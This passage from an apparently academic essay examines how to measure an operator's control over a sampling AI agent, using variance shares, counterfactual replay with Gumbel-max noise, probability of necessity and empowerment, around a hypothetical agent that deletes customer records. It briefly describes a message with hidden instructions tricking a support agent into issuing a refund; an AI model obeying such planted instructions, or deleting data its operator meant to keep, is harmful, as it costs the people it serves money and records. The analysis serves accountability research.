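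| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than twice | Below 20% |
| More than three times | Close to 0 |

The scores are the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's permission or fires unless the operator stops it. In both versions, the operator makes the final decision on every shot. But when the machine is much better than the operator, the operator will nearly always follow its recommendations and so barely affect the distribution of outcomes. Douer and Meyer conclude that the demand to keep a human "in the loop" can be misleading. They worry that the human may be blamed for decisions the machine effectively made.

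This is a useful warning about people who are there to press a button, but it is less clear that the score measures *control*. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in a laboratory, where 60 people sorted items into intact and defective with the help of a classification system. The measured scores were mostly near the predicted ones, with a large exception for people who had poor information and an accurate system. The model predicted a score of 12% for them, but they scored 46%, because they overrated their own ability and overruled the system too often. Overruling it raised their score, even though they would have sorted the items better by ignoring their own information altogether.

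### Where the random draw goes

Douer and Meyer assume that there is "no internal noise" within the combined system. This lets them attribute to the human any uncertainty that remains once the automation's variables are known. The machine's sensors can misread, but their readings are among those variables. They also assume that the machine's inputs and algorithm determine which action it selects, which isn't true of a sampling agent.

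Suppose Mara always uses instruction A. The outcome still varies, because 2% of runs delete the records. If we leave the draw out of the automation's variables, we can't use them to predict which runs these are, so all the uncertainty remains and Mara's score is 1. If we include the draw, no uncertainty remains and her score is 0. The score changes only because we classified the draw differently, while Mara, the agent and the server stayed the same. A score of 1 is particularly odd, because it attributes all the variation to Mara even though she did the same thing every time.

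Including the draw seems better, since it is part of the machine rather than Mara. If she used instructions A and B equally often, she would score between 23% and 25%, depending on how much the unlucky draws under one instruction overlap with those under the other. But the formula also includes the action that the automation selects, which for Mara's agent is the deletion itself, so applied literally it gives her 0 whatever she does. The formula suits a person who acts after receiving the machine's output. Mara acts first and influences the outcome through the agent's choice, so holding that choice fixed hides her influence.

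The score also can't be computed for a single run, because a single event has no distribution. Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* and offer two other measures for single events. One compares how much the person's own information and the machine's information shaped the person's beliefs. The other measures how reasonable the chosen action was, given what the person knew, by dividing $e^{U}$ for that action by $e^{U}$ for the best one available, where $U$ is expected utility.

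We could try the second of these on Mara's choice of A. If losing the records would mean 40 hours of extra work, writing B would have saved about 41 minutes on average, even after the five minutes it takes to write. That makes A about half as reasonable as B if we measure in hours, but almost perfectly unreasonable if we measure in minutes, so the number is meaningless until someone justifies the unit. With either unit, it is useful for judging how careless Mara was, but it doesn't measure how much control she had.

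### Three operators who get the wrong score

Suppose one operator has thought hard about the risks and always gives instruction B, while another always gives instruction A out of laziness. Both score zero for control, because a choice that never varies explains none of the variance in outcomes. The test therefore can't distinguish the careful operator from the lazy one, and it ranks both below someone who switches between A and B.

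An operator who tosses a coin to choose between A and B still gets the 0.9% of the variance and 9% of the entropy calculated above, even though the coin makes the decision. He also makes the loss of the records about ten times more likely than it would be if he always used B.

A defender of the test could propose counting only the variation that comes from the operator's reasons, not the coin. This solves the problem of the coin-tosser but not that of the careful operator, who has the same good reason to write B every day and so never varies.

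*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real case of an operator who rightly agrees with a reliable machine, in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, one of the thirty sensors fails and reports that a full tank is empty. The operator's own sense of which tanks are full is right about 90% of the time, but 99.975% of the alerts are correct. If he thinks a tank is full despite an alert, there is still a 99.8% chance that it's empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels and an unnecessary check costs 750, so he should press the button after every alert. His actions then follow the alerts exactly, so he scores zero.

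The researchers told five people at the factory about an incident of this kind in which 2,000 litres of milk were lost. The control-room operator thought the man who pressed the button had little responsibility. The other four, including the shift supervisor and the chief financial officer, held him fully responsible. Douer and colleagues think these four were making the well-known error of blaming a person for what the situation produced.

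They may well be right that he wasn't to blame, but that is because he made a sensible decision. He could have climbed the ladder and looked into the tank, and he had a good reason not to. Another operator might press the button at every alert because he doesn't care what happens to the milk. His actions would also follow the alerts exactly, so he would also score zero, but that wouldn't excuse him.

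Guidance control gives better answers here because it doesn't require anything to vary. In Assassin, the mayor dies whatever Sam decides, so the outcome has no variation for Sam's decision to explain, yet we still think Sam is to blame. Guidance control depends on how the process that produced his action would have responded to other reasons, and a record of what people actually did may contain very little information about that.

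### Analysing variance is not analysing causes

Biologists had much the same argument about genes. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, objected to using a trait's heritability (the share of its variance due to genetic differences) to judge how far a change of environment could alter it. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks tells us nothing about who contributed more. Genes and environment combine in the second way, so there is no answer to how much of any one person's height came from each.

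Geneticists therefore ask how much of the *variation* in height goes with variation in genes, which is a question they can answer. Lewontin complains that people then treat the answer as if it were about causes. Variance shares depend on which genes and environments are common in a population. A gene with a powerful effect contributes no variance if everybody has the same version of it. A trait can have a heritability of 100% but change completely in a new environment, which is why some inherited diseases are treatable.

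The loss of the records can't be divided into a share due to Mara's instruction and a share due to the draw, because it usually takes both the wrong instruction and a bad draw. For about 98% of draws, the records survive under both instructions. For most of the rest, they are lost under A and safe under B. If Mara always writes A, all the variance comes from the draw because her instruction never varies, but switching to B would still make the loss twenty times less likely.

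Lewontin adds that removing a source of variance can increase the total. This is possible because the sources don't always contribute separate parts of the total. If Mara stops alternating and always uses A, for example, she removes one source of variation, but the variance of the outcome nearly doubles, from 0.0104 to 0.0196.

Lewontin says we should instead study the "norm of reaction", a table of the results that each combination of genes and environment would produce. The table of Mara's two instructions and their deletion rates is a simple norm of reaction, and it doesn't depend on how often she uses each instruction. But her share of the variance would drop from 0.9% to 0.02% if she used A in 99 runs out of 100. *Diversity and its causes* asks whether a variance analysis ought to use an even distribution of genes and environments, one that suits the researcher, or the one that history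 produced. It isn't obvious which distribution of instructions to use either.

In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, the philosopher Robert Northcott (2008) defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with that cause minus the level with a specified alternative, keeping everything else the same. In an invented example, fertiliser accounts for 36 times as much of the variation in plant height as breed does. But if a farmer can afford either a slightly better mix of fertilisers or the best breed for every plant, the farmer should buy the breed, because it adds 5 units of height and the fertiliser adds only 3. Similarly, Mara's choice of A has a strength of 1.9 percentage points compared with B, and zero compared with A plus the word "please".

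This seems to rule out using a share of variance to measure how much control an operator had over a particular deletion. An obvious repair is to let the operator's input vary over all its possible settings, including any she never uses, but the resulting measure would instead capture what she can change by intervening.

### Comparing designs over many runs

These measures can still be useful for more modest purposes. Northcott accepts that variance is the right thing to measure when we care about variance itself, as when a buyer wants plants of uniform height. Douer and Meyer offer their score as a tool for comparing designs before anyone builds them. They also say that it needs stable probabilities, so it isn't reliable while an operator is still learning to use a system.

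Suppose a company is choosing between Mara's agent and another that deletes the records in 1.05% of runs whatever anyone writes. If its staff use A and B equally often, the two agents lose the same number of records on average. The staff's share of the variance is 0.9% with Mara's agent and zero with the other. The difference is small, but it correctly identifies the agent that people can influence. The comparison is valid because both agents receive the same mix of instructions.

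The share also depends heavily on what we count as one outcome. Suppose many companies like the hosting company described earlier each choose A or B, with equal probability, for all of their 1,000 servers. Each would have about 20 losses with A and one with B. The choice would contribute $9.5^2 \approx 90$ to the variance in the number of losses, and the draws about 10. The choice would then explain 90% of the variance, up from 0.9%, although the agent and the instructions are the same, and the test would agree with common sense. The choice explains more than half of the variance once a company has about 115 servers.

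Even over many runs, a source's share of the variance depends on what else varies. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran agents five times on each of a set of professional tasks. They split the variance of the scores into variance between tasks, which they treat as signal, and variance between runs of the same task, which they treat as noise. This is a sensible way to check a benchmark, but if all the tasks had been equally difficult, the signal would have fallen to zero without the agents becoming any more random.

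A design therefore passes the variance-based test only if differences between operators' inputs have a large effect on outcomes relative to the remaining randomness. An operator who approves or rejects an agent's proposals needs information the agent lacks, and must be right to act on it often enough. If the operator writes instructions instead, the agent's results must depend strongly on what she writes.

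When harms are rare, no safe design can pass the test on a single run. If B still deletes the records in 0.1% of runs and Mara uses the two instructions equally often, A would have to delete them in about two thirds of runs before her choice explained half the variance. If A deleted them every time, her choice would explain 99.8%. A designer could therefore increase the operator's share by adding a button that destroys the records, as long as people sometimes pressed it. To use the test sensibly, a designer has to fix the range of instructions beforehand, count losses over many runs, and check separately that the losses are acceptably few.

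## Control as making the difference to what happened

A share of the variation describes many runs, but Mara's company wants to know about the one that lost its records. The counterfactual test applies to that single run. In the test's simplest form, a person controlled an outcome if it would not have happened but for what she did. Lawyers use the same "but-for" test for causation. Oberst and Sontag (2019) note in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that a patient in a malpractice case has to show that proper care would have prevented the injury.

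If Mara had never started the agent, it would not have deleted anything, but the same is true of anyone who starts an agent. The useful comparison is to imagine that she typed the careful instruction, B, with everything else unchanged, and see whether the records survive. But "everything else" might include the random draw, so we have to decide whether the imagined run gets new random numbers or the ones her actual run used.

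### Running it again with new numbers

The obvious way to test whether instruction B would have saved the records is to restore the server from a saved copy, give the agent B and let it run. The records survive 99.9% of the time, but they also survive 98% of the time if we give instruction A again. The high survival rate under B is therefore not strong evidence that B would have saved them, because nearly all of the apparent benefit comes from running the agent a second time.

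By this method, Mara could be 98% confident that the records would have survived if she had done exactly what she did. But if we imagine conditions that actually held, we should get the outcome that actually happened. Tian and Pearl call this the consistency condition in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), and the method violates it.

Tools for debugging agents have the same problem. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of a failed run with several corrected versions, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. Suppose we applied this rule to Mara's instruction and tried three trivial rewordings, each with the same 2% risk. At least one rerun would almost certainly keep the records, so the rule would count her wording as responsible even though none of the rewordings was safer.

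*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) compares rates instead of looking for one success. In one example, a message with hidden instructions tricks a customer-support agent into issuing a refund. To find the step that caused the refund, the software keeps the earlier steps, redraws one step, and runs the rest forward many times. However, redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws the later step that caused the refund, so the irrelevant step seems to matter too. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference.

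That rule finds the point in a run after which the outcome was settled. It can't separate the effect of Mara's wording from the effect of the random draws, because her instruction comes before all of them. Shah suggests using the same random numbers in both branches to isolate a step's own effect, but leaves this for later work because it is hard to do once the texts diverge.

Comparing the 2% and the 0.1% is a sound way to see what the two instructions tend to do, but it doesn't use the fact that this particular run went wrong.

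### Keeping the noise

To reuse the noise, we need a rule for how the same random numbers would have worked with different probabilities. Oberst and Sontag proposed a rule based on a sampling method called the Gumbel-max trick, and Chatzi and colleagues apply it to language models. Instead of drawing one random number for each position in the text, the sampler draws a separate number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest total:

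$$\text{next token} = \underset{t}{\arg\max}\,\left(\log p_t + g_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, and each $g_t$ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, which can be computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1. With this distribution, the sampler chooses each token $t$ with probability exactly $p_t$, so nobody could tell from the frequencies that it works this way.

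Take the customer-support agent from the earlier example, at temperature 1. We can add the noise directly to the scores, because they differ from the log-probabilities by the same amount for every option. The noise values here are invented:

| Option | Score | Noise | Total | Total if the score for denying were −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 0.4 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
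| Ask to clarify | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Deny request | −1.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

The agent denies the request because that option received a noise value so high that it comes up only about one time in fifty. If we hold the noise fixed, there is a definite answer to whether a different instruction would have changed what the agent did in this run. An instruction that lowered the score for denying to −2 would have led the agent to look up the order instead. If the instruction had lowered the score only to −1.2, denying would still have won, with a total of 2.7.

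Oberst and Sontag chose this method because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. If the noise stays the same, a change can switch the agent's choice to another option only if it raises that option's probability relative to that of the original choice. So if the change makes the original choice more likely relative to every other option, the agent makes the same choice again.

The algorithm in Chatzi and colleagues has four steps:

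1. During the original run, save the state of the random number generator at each token. This takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary.
2. Keep the text up to the point of the change, and make the change.
3. At each later position, restore the saved state for that position, regenerate the noise, compute the new probabilities and pick the token with the highest total.
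4. Continue until the model produces the token that ends its output.

In one test, a small open model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, then continued it after her name was changed to Maeve in the first sentence. With new noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical, but the ending changed from Lyra losing everything she loves to Maeve getting her lost sailor back. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship instead changed only the last few words. Small changes to the wording can therefore affect what comes much later, even with the same noise.

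Reusing the seed isn't enough to give each part of the output its original noise. Chatzi and colleagues changed a word partway through the output, so restarting from the seed would have given the continuation the noise that originally produced the opening. In an agent, other software may also draw random numbers from the same sequence, which can change the ones the model receives.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) measured how often a run restored from a snapshot differs from the live run. They used a fixed script in place of a language model, in a test environment whose tools failed at random, and saved snapshots at 24 points. When they restored each snapshot with the original seed, the continuation differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases at a 5% tool failure rate, and in 20 of the 24 at a 20% rate. Five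 restored copies always agreed with each other, so comparing copies would not have revealed the error. The live run had already used some of its random numbers by the time of the snapshot, but the copies started the random sequence again from the beginning. When the researchers also restored the position in the sequence, all 24 continuations matched the live run.

### Recovering noise that nobody saved

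Sometimes only the finished text is available. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, work backwards from it. At each position:

1. They draw a winning total for the token that appears in the text, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the log of the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all tokens.
2. They draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution centred on its own score and cut off at the winning total, so that none of them can win.
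3. They subtract each token's score from its total, which leaves the noise.

Many sets of noise could have produced the same text, and this method selects one at random from the correct distribution. An investigator with the text of Mara's run and access to the model could therefore draw hundreds of such sets, replay each under instruction B, and count how often the records survive.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to check how cleanly other researchers' techniques alter a model. They edited a small model to place the Louvre in Rome, then replayed 75 sentences in which the original model had placed it in Paris. About 55% of the new sentences mentioned Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris, and unrelated details often changed too.

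In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply recovered noise to human-written text. They work out what noise would have made a language model produce a student's summary, then replay that noise with a request for a better mark. This is meant to give the student an improved version that still resembles the original. Four teachers compared these versions with ones from a model told to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the student's work 62% of the time.

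The student did not write by adding Gumbel noise to a model's scores, and McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a modelling choice. The Gumbel noise recovered for an AI agent is also a useful fiction if the agent's software used an ordinary sampler with one random number per token.

### The probability of necessity

When we don't know the noise, we can still ask how likely it is that the instruction made the difference. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the supposed cause, given that both did in fact occur. In Mara's case:

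$$PN = P(\text{records survive under B} \mid \text{Mara gave A and the records were lost})$$

Suppose, as before, that we treat the whole run as one draw with two possible results. Oberst and Sontag prove that with only two results, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity. Here this means that there is no draw for which B would lose the records and A would keep them. Out of every 1,000 equally likely draws, then, 20 lose the records under A, and one of those 20 would also lose them under B. The other 19 would not, so

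$$PN = \frac{0.02 - 0.001}{0.02} = 0.95$$

This is much more informative than the rerun with new numbers. If the alternative is instruction A with "please" added, which leaves the risk at 2%, the probability of necessity is zero, whereas the rerun would have given 98%.

According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held someone responsible if the risk with the supposed cause is more than twice the risk without it. They show that this is a cautious way to apply the standard "more probable than not". If nothing else influenced both the cause and the outcome, doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity of at least 50%. Mara's choice multiplied the risk by 20.

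The exact 95% figure depends on treating the run as a single two-way draw. In a real run of thousands of tokens, monotonicity could fail. For instance, instruction B might lead the agent to look for files that have no other copy, and then occasionally mishandle them in runs where it would never have opened the folder under A. The probability of necessity would then be above 95%.

### The same probabilities, different answers

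Tian and Pearl also work out how far the two risks, $p_A$ and $p_B$, can take us without monotonicity:

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p_A - p_B)}{p_A} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min(p_A,\; 1 - p_B)}{p_A}$$

For Mara, this gives a range from 95% to 100%. But suppose her agent were much worse, and lost the records in 50% of runs under A and 40% under B. Now the range is from 20% to 100%, and the answer depends on how the draws under the two instructions are related:

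| Relation between the draws | Risks of 50% and 40% | Mara's risks of 2% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| In step | 20% | 95% |
| Independent | 60% | 99.9% |
| Opposite | 100% | 100% |

To derive the middle column, suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent deletes the records under A if the number is below 0.5. If the draws are in step, the agent deletes them under B if the number is below 0.4. Four-fifths of the numbers that lead to deletion under A then also lead to deletion under B, so B would have saved the records only 20% of the time. If the draws are opposite, the agent deletes the records under B if the number is above 0.6. No number leads to deletion under both instructions, so B would certainly have saved them. If B uses a separate number, it would have saved them 60% of the time.

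All three samplers have the same risks, so nobody could tell them apart however many times they ran the agent. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) makes the general point that no data from observing or interacting with the world can identify the mechanism. It suggests choosing one that makes estimates less variable, which is sensible in research but an odd basis for deciding whether Mara was in control.

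Oberst and Sontag give a case in which the answer depends on something as trivial as the order of a list. We can retell it with an agent that picks one of four folders to clear:

| Folder | Probability with the actual instruction | Probability with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The sampler lays the probabilities end to end, and the agent cleared folder 2, so the random number was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the sampler lists the folders in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same number would have selected folder 3 under the other instruction. If it lists them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the number would have selected folder 4. If folder 3 holds the customer records, whether the other instruction would have destroyed them depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the folders.

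Gumbel-max rules out folder 3, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves folder 2 as likely as before. This is a reason to like Gumbel-max's answer, but it isn't evidence that a particular agent's sampler works that way. When Chatzi and colleagues reused the original noise in an ordinary sampler, the texts were closer to the originals than texts made with new noise, but not as close as those made with Gumbel-max. They also warn that top-p sampling can break the stability property.

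Engineers can read the code of an agent's sampler, whereas nobody can look up the mechanism that decides whether a patient recovers. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of a system's causes can narrow the range of possible answers about what caused an outcome. For an agent, the code and the saved noise could sometimes narrow that range to a single answer.

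### Whether responsibility can depend on the sampler

It may still seem strange for Mara's responsibility to depend on a detail of software that she has never seen.

One answer is that responsibility for outcomes often depends on hidden facts. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one it is, and they all fire, killing the prisoner. Only the marksman with the live bullets caused the death, although all ten made the same choice with the same information. A human's responsibility for what an AI agent does may likewise depend on the workings of the agent's sampler.

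The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the live bullet is part of what killed the prisoner, while the relation between the draws under A and B affects only what would have happened in a run that never took place. Two operators could give the same instruction to agents with the same probabilities, and the same commands could delete the same files, yet only one operator would have "made the difference". A software update that changed no probabilities could change which operator that was. Anyone who agrees with Frankfurt that Sam is to blame for a killing he could not have avoided already has reason to doubt that control depends on making the difference in this sense.

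The test can also give perverse results. Suppose Mara had carefully written B and still lost the records, which happens in one run in a thousand. The bounds then run from 0% to 100%. If the draws are independent, there is a 98% chance that the *careless* instruction would have saved the records. Her care would have made the difference between keeping and losing them, but it would be absurd to blame her for it.

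A same-noise answer seems relevant to why these records were lost, and perhaps to who should pay for them, but it is a poor measure of the control that blame requires. The sampler often makes little difference to the answer. Unless the risks are very high, the width of the range of possible answers equals the smaller risk divided by the larger one, which is five percentage points in Mara's case. The sampler matters most when the two instructions are about equally dangerous, which is also when we have the least reason to blame anyone for choosing the wrong one.

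Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which averages a person's causal responsibility over all the situations that the person considered possible beforehand. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as the others to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If Mara knew the risks, her degree of blame is the chance that A would lose records that B would have kept, which is between 1.9% and 2% whichever sampler is used. Leo, who gave the same instruction and was lucky, has the same degree of blame. That fits the earlier conclusion that the two are equally to blame, though 2% doesn't measure *how* blameworthy they are, because that also depends on how much was at stake.

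### Backups and shared causes

Even with the noise settled, the but-for test fails when something else would have caused the same outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses the standard example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, though it was surely a cause.

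Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event, to handle such cases. In the 2015 version, an act is a cause of an outcome if both occurred and, with some set of other facts held as they actually were, changing the act would have prevented the outcome. (A further clause excludes irrelevant additions, so Suzy's throwing *and sneezing* is not a cause.) Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy didn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw wasn't, because changing it makes no difference whichever facts we hold fixed.

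Suppose that Mara's server also had a badly written clean-up script, which would have erased the records at midnight if they had still been there. Under the but-for test, her instruction was not a cause, since the records would have been gone by morning anyway. On Halpern's definition, we hold fixed that the script erased nothing, so her instruction was a cause if the records would have survived under B with the same noise. Fischer gets a similar result by assuming that Jack does not fire his rifle.

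The definition applies only once we have fixed all the background factors, including the noise, so the problem of the noise remains. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend the definition to several decision-makers acting under chance. They use a Gumbel-max model and warn that the choice of model can greatly affect what counts as a cause.

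They also show that holding facts fixed can mislead when one party reacts to another. In one case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. The same could happen with an agent that checks for backups. Suppose Mara copies the records, and the agent sees the copy and deletes the original to save space. If we hold the deletion fixed, her copy counts as what saved the data, although the agent would probably have left the original alone if she had not made the copy.

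Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose a definition that accounts for what each party knew when it acted. In a simulated card game, correcting for such cases changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method used to calculate them.

The degree of responsibility itself comes from Chockler and Halpern. They define it as

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

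where $N$ is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on this person's act. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before one vote matters, so each has a degree of 1/6.

Suppose now that Mara's agent has to show its exact delete command to two reviewers, and both approve it. Since the agent has already drawn the command, no noise comes between their decisions and the deletion. (We have to assume that a refusal would have ended the matter, and that the agent would not have tried another way to delete the same files.) Their degrees of responsibility depend on the rule:

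| Rule | Would one refusal have stopped it? | $N$ | Degree for each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| One approval is enough | No | 1 | 1/2 |

The degrees don't have to add up to 1. When both reviewers must approve, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If one approval is enough and ten reviewers all approve, each has a degree of 1/10. The degree also depends on whether the reviewers decide separately. If the second reviewer always copies the first, the first has a degree of 1 even when one approval is enough, because both would have refused if the first had.

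These numbers are useful to a designer because they show how close each reviewer was to being able to stop the deletion alone. They don't measure shares of blame, since a reviewer who approves a command without reading it is no less careless when a colleague does the same. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to a person, both of which seem necessary for moral questions.

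### What a design has to record

For a design to pass the counterfactual test, the operator must have had an alternative that would have prevented the harm in that very run, and somebody must be able to show it afterwards. The first condition concerns the agent and the options it gives people. The second requires a record of:

- the exact model, the full text it received, the sampler's code and its settings;
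- the state of the random number generator at each token, and not only the seed;
- the files as they were at the start, everything the server sent back, and any random numbers that the tools used;
- enough about the hardware and batching to reproduce the arithmetic.

The investigator should also decide which alternative to test before replaying anything. With enough attempts, some pointless rewording will probably save the records.

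Before changing the instruction, the investigator has to replay the run unchanged. If the records survive that replay, the record of the run is incomplete and a replay under B would prove nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers always report how often a restored run matches the original. They examined several existing methods that intervene on agents partway through a run, and none reported this figure, though each needed it. They also warn against comparing only the final results, because in their own test every restored run got the same final score as the live run, even when its steps were different.

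A company that rents its model from a provider may be unable to do any of this, because it controls neither the sampler nor the batching. Shah found that a local model serving one request at a time replayed exactly with a fixed seed, but treats hosted models as irreducibly random. The company can still estimate the two risks by running both instructions many times on copies of the server. If A is more than twice as risky as B, the careless instruction probably made the difference, however the provider's sampler works. If the risks are closer than that, the company may never find out whether the instruction made the difference.

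## Control as the power to intervene

Under the intervention-based test, Mara has control to the extent that setting something differently changes what the agent is likely to do. How her particular run turned out is irrelevant.

### Setting a variable

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with a "do" operator. P(deletion | do(B)) is the probability of deletion if somebody sets the instruction to B and leaves everything else to run as usual. This can differ from P(deletion | B), the proportion of runs that end in deletion among those where operators happened to write B.

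For example, suppose a company has tidy servers and cluttered ones. On the tidy servers, the agent loses the records in 0.1% of runs with instruction A and 0.01% with instruction B. On the cluttered servers, it loses them in 10% of runs with A and 1% with B. The staff know which servers are risky, so they use B on the cluttered ones and A on the tidy ones. In their logs, losses will appear in 1% of runs with B and 0.1% with A, so B will look ten times as dangerous as A. But on any one server, switching from A to B would cut the risk by 90%.

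The philosopher James Woodward builds an account of causation on the same idea. Roughly, one variable causes another if, in some circumstances, an intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. The intervention must affect the second variable only through the first. If Mara's boss told her to write B and also made a backup, we couldn't conclude that the instruction saved the data.

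For Mara, the effect of the instruction is

$$P(\text{deletion} \mid do(A)) - P(\text{deletion} \mid do(B)) = 0.02 - 0.001 = 0.019$$

or 1.9 percentage points. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define interventions and counterfactuals in the same notation, which makes the difference between them easy to see. They use ε for all the background factors in a run, which for Mara's agent would include the sampling noise. To find the effect of do(B), we add up the probabilities of every ε that leads to a deletion when the instruction is B. The counterfactual test instead takes an ε that led to a deletion under A and replays it under B.

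The sum for do(B) is 0.1% whether Mara's run went well or badly, and it's the same for every sampler with the same probabilities. We can't use it to determine whether B would have saved these particular records, but it gives Mara and Leo the same score, which fits the view that they are equally to blame. The test also matches the repair that worked best for Fischer's outer stage, which was to require only that the alternative would have made the outcome less likely.

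### Range, size and precision

An operator's power depends partly on which settings she can change. Mara can choose the instruction, but the company that hosts the model may not let her change the sampler. Her power also depends on how much each setting changes the probabilities. Writing B removes 95% of the risk, while adding "please" to A removes none. Finally, it depends on how precisely she can choose what the agent does. With a stop button, she could save the records only by giving up the rest of the clean-up, whereas an instruction can exclude a single folder.

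In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) measured something close to these three dimensions. They call an output reachable if some input produces it from a given starting text. A model is controllable over a range of outputs if users can reach the whole range from nearly every starting text, and it is well calibrated if its output closely follows the request.

In one test, three small language models wrote stories with a requested formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt were told whether the story was too formal or not formal enough. Without examples, no model covered the full range within five turns. With five examples, two did, but they often overshot when corrected. In a separate comparison of model sizes, even the largest model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average without examples, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Sampling made little difference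 to the overall pattern. All these models are tiny compared with the ones behind today's agents, and the larger ones did better, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems. But they show that a user may be able to get every result in a range without being able to get the one she asks for.

A person can be able to reach an outcome through a sampling agent and still have very little power to bring it about. If an outcome counts as reachable whenever some input gives it at least a 2% probability, Mara can reach the deletion by typing A, even though typing A would be a very unreliable way to delete records.

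It can also take many runs to discover which outcomes are reachable. Cheng and colleagues prove that the following number of runs is enough:

$$m \ge \max\left(N, \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of possible outcomes, *p* is the smallest probability we care about, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing an outcome at least that likely. With two outcomes and δ at 5%, an operator would need 183 test runs to find a 2% risk and 3,688 to find a 0.1% risk.

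### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a single measure of a person's or machine's influence and called it empowerment. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea by asking whether it's better to own a corkscrew than not to. Most people would say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because owning one gives them more options.

Formally, empowerment is the most information that a person's inputs can carry to the outcomes they later observe:

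$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S)$$

*A* is the input and *S* is the outcome. *I*(*A*;*S*) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which learning the input reduces our uncertainty about the outcome. The distribution *p*(*a*) describes how often the person uses each input, and we choose the one that maximizes the mutual information. The calculation uses the effects of interventions, so correlation alone between input and outcome doesn't count. If there is no randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the person can bring about, so someone who can get to any of eight rooms has 3 bits.

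Empowerment solves the problem of the unvarying operator, who scored zero on the variance-based test. We calculate it as if operators were free to choose any input, regardless of what they usually write, so the careful operator who always writes B and the lazy one who always writes A get the same positive score. A measure of power should score them equally, since they have the same agent and the same options, but we need something else to judge which of them used that power well.

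Mara's empowerment in choosing between A and B is about 0.008 bits, a maximum reached when she uses A in about 40% of runs. An operator who could only choose between a 40% and a 60% risk of losing the records would have 0.029 bits, nearly four times as much. Bits, like shares of variance, are therefore a bad unit for rare harms, since anybody with records to protect would prefer to be in Mara's position.

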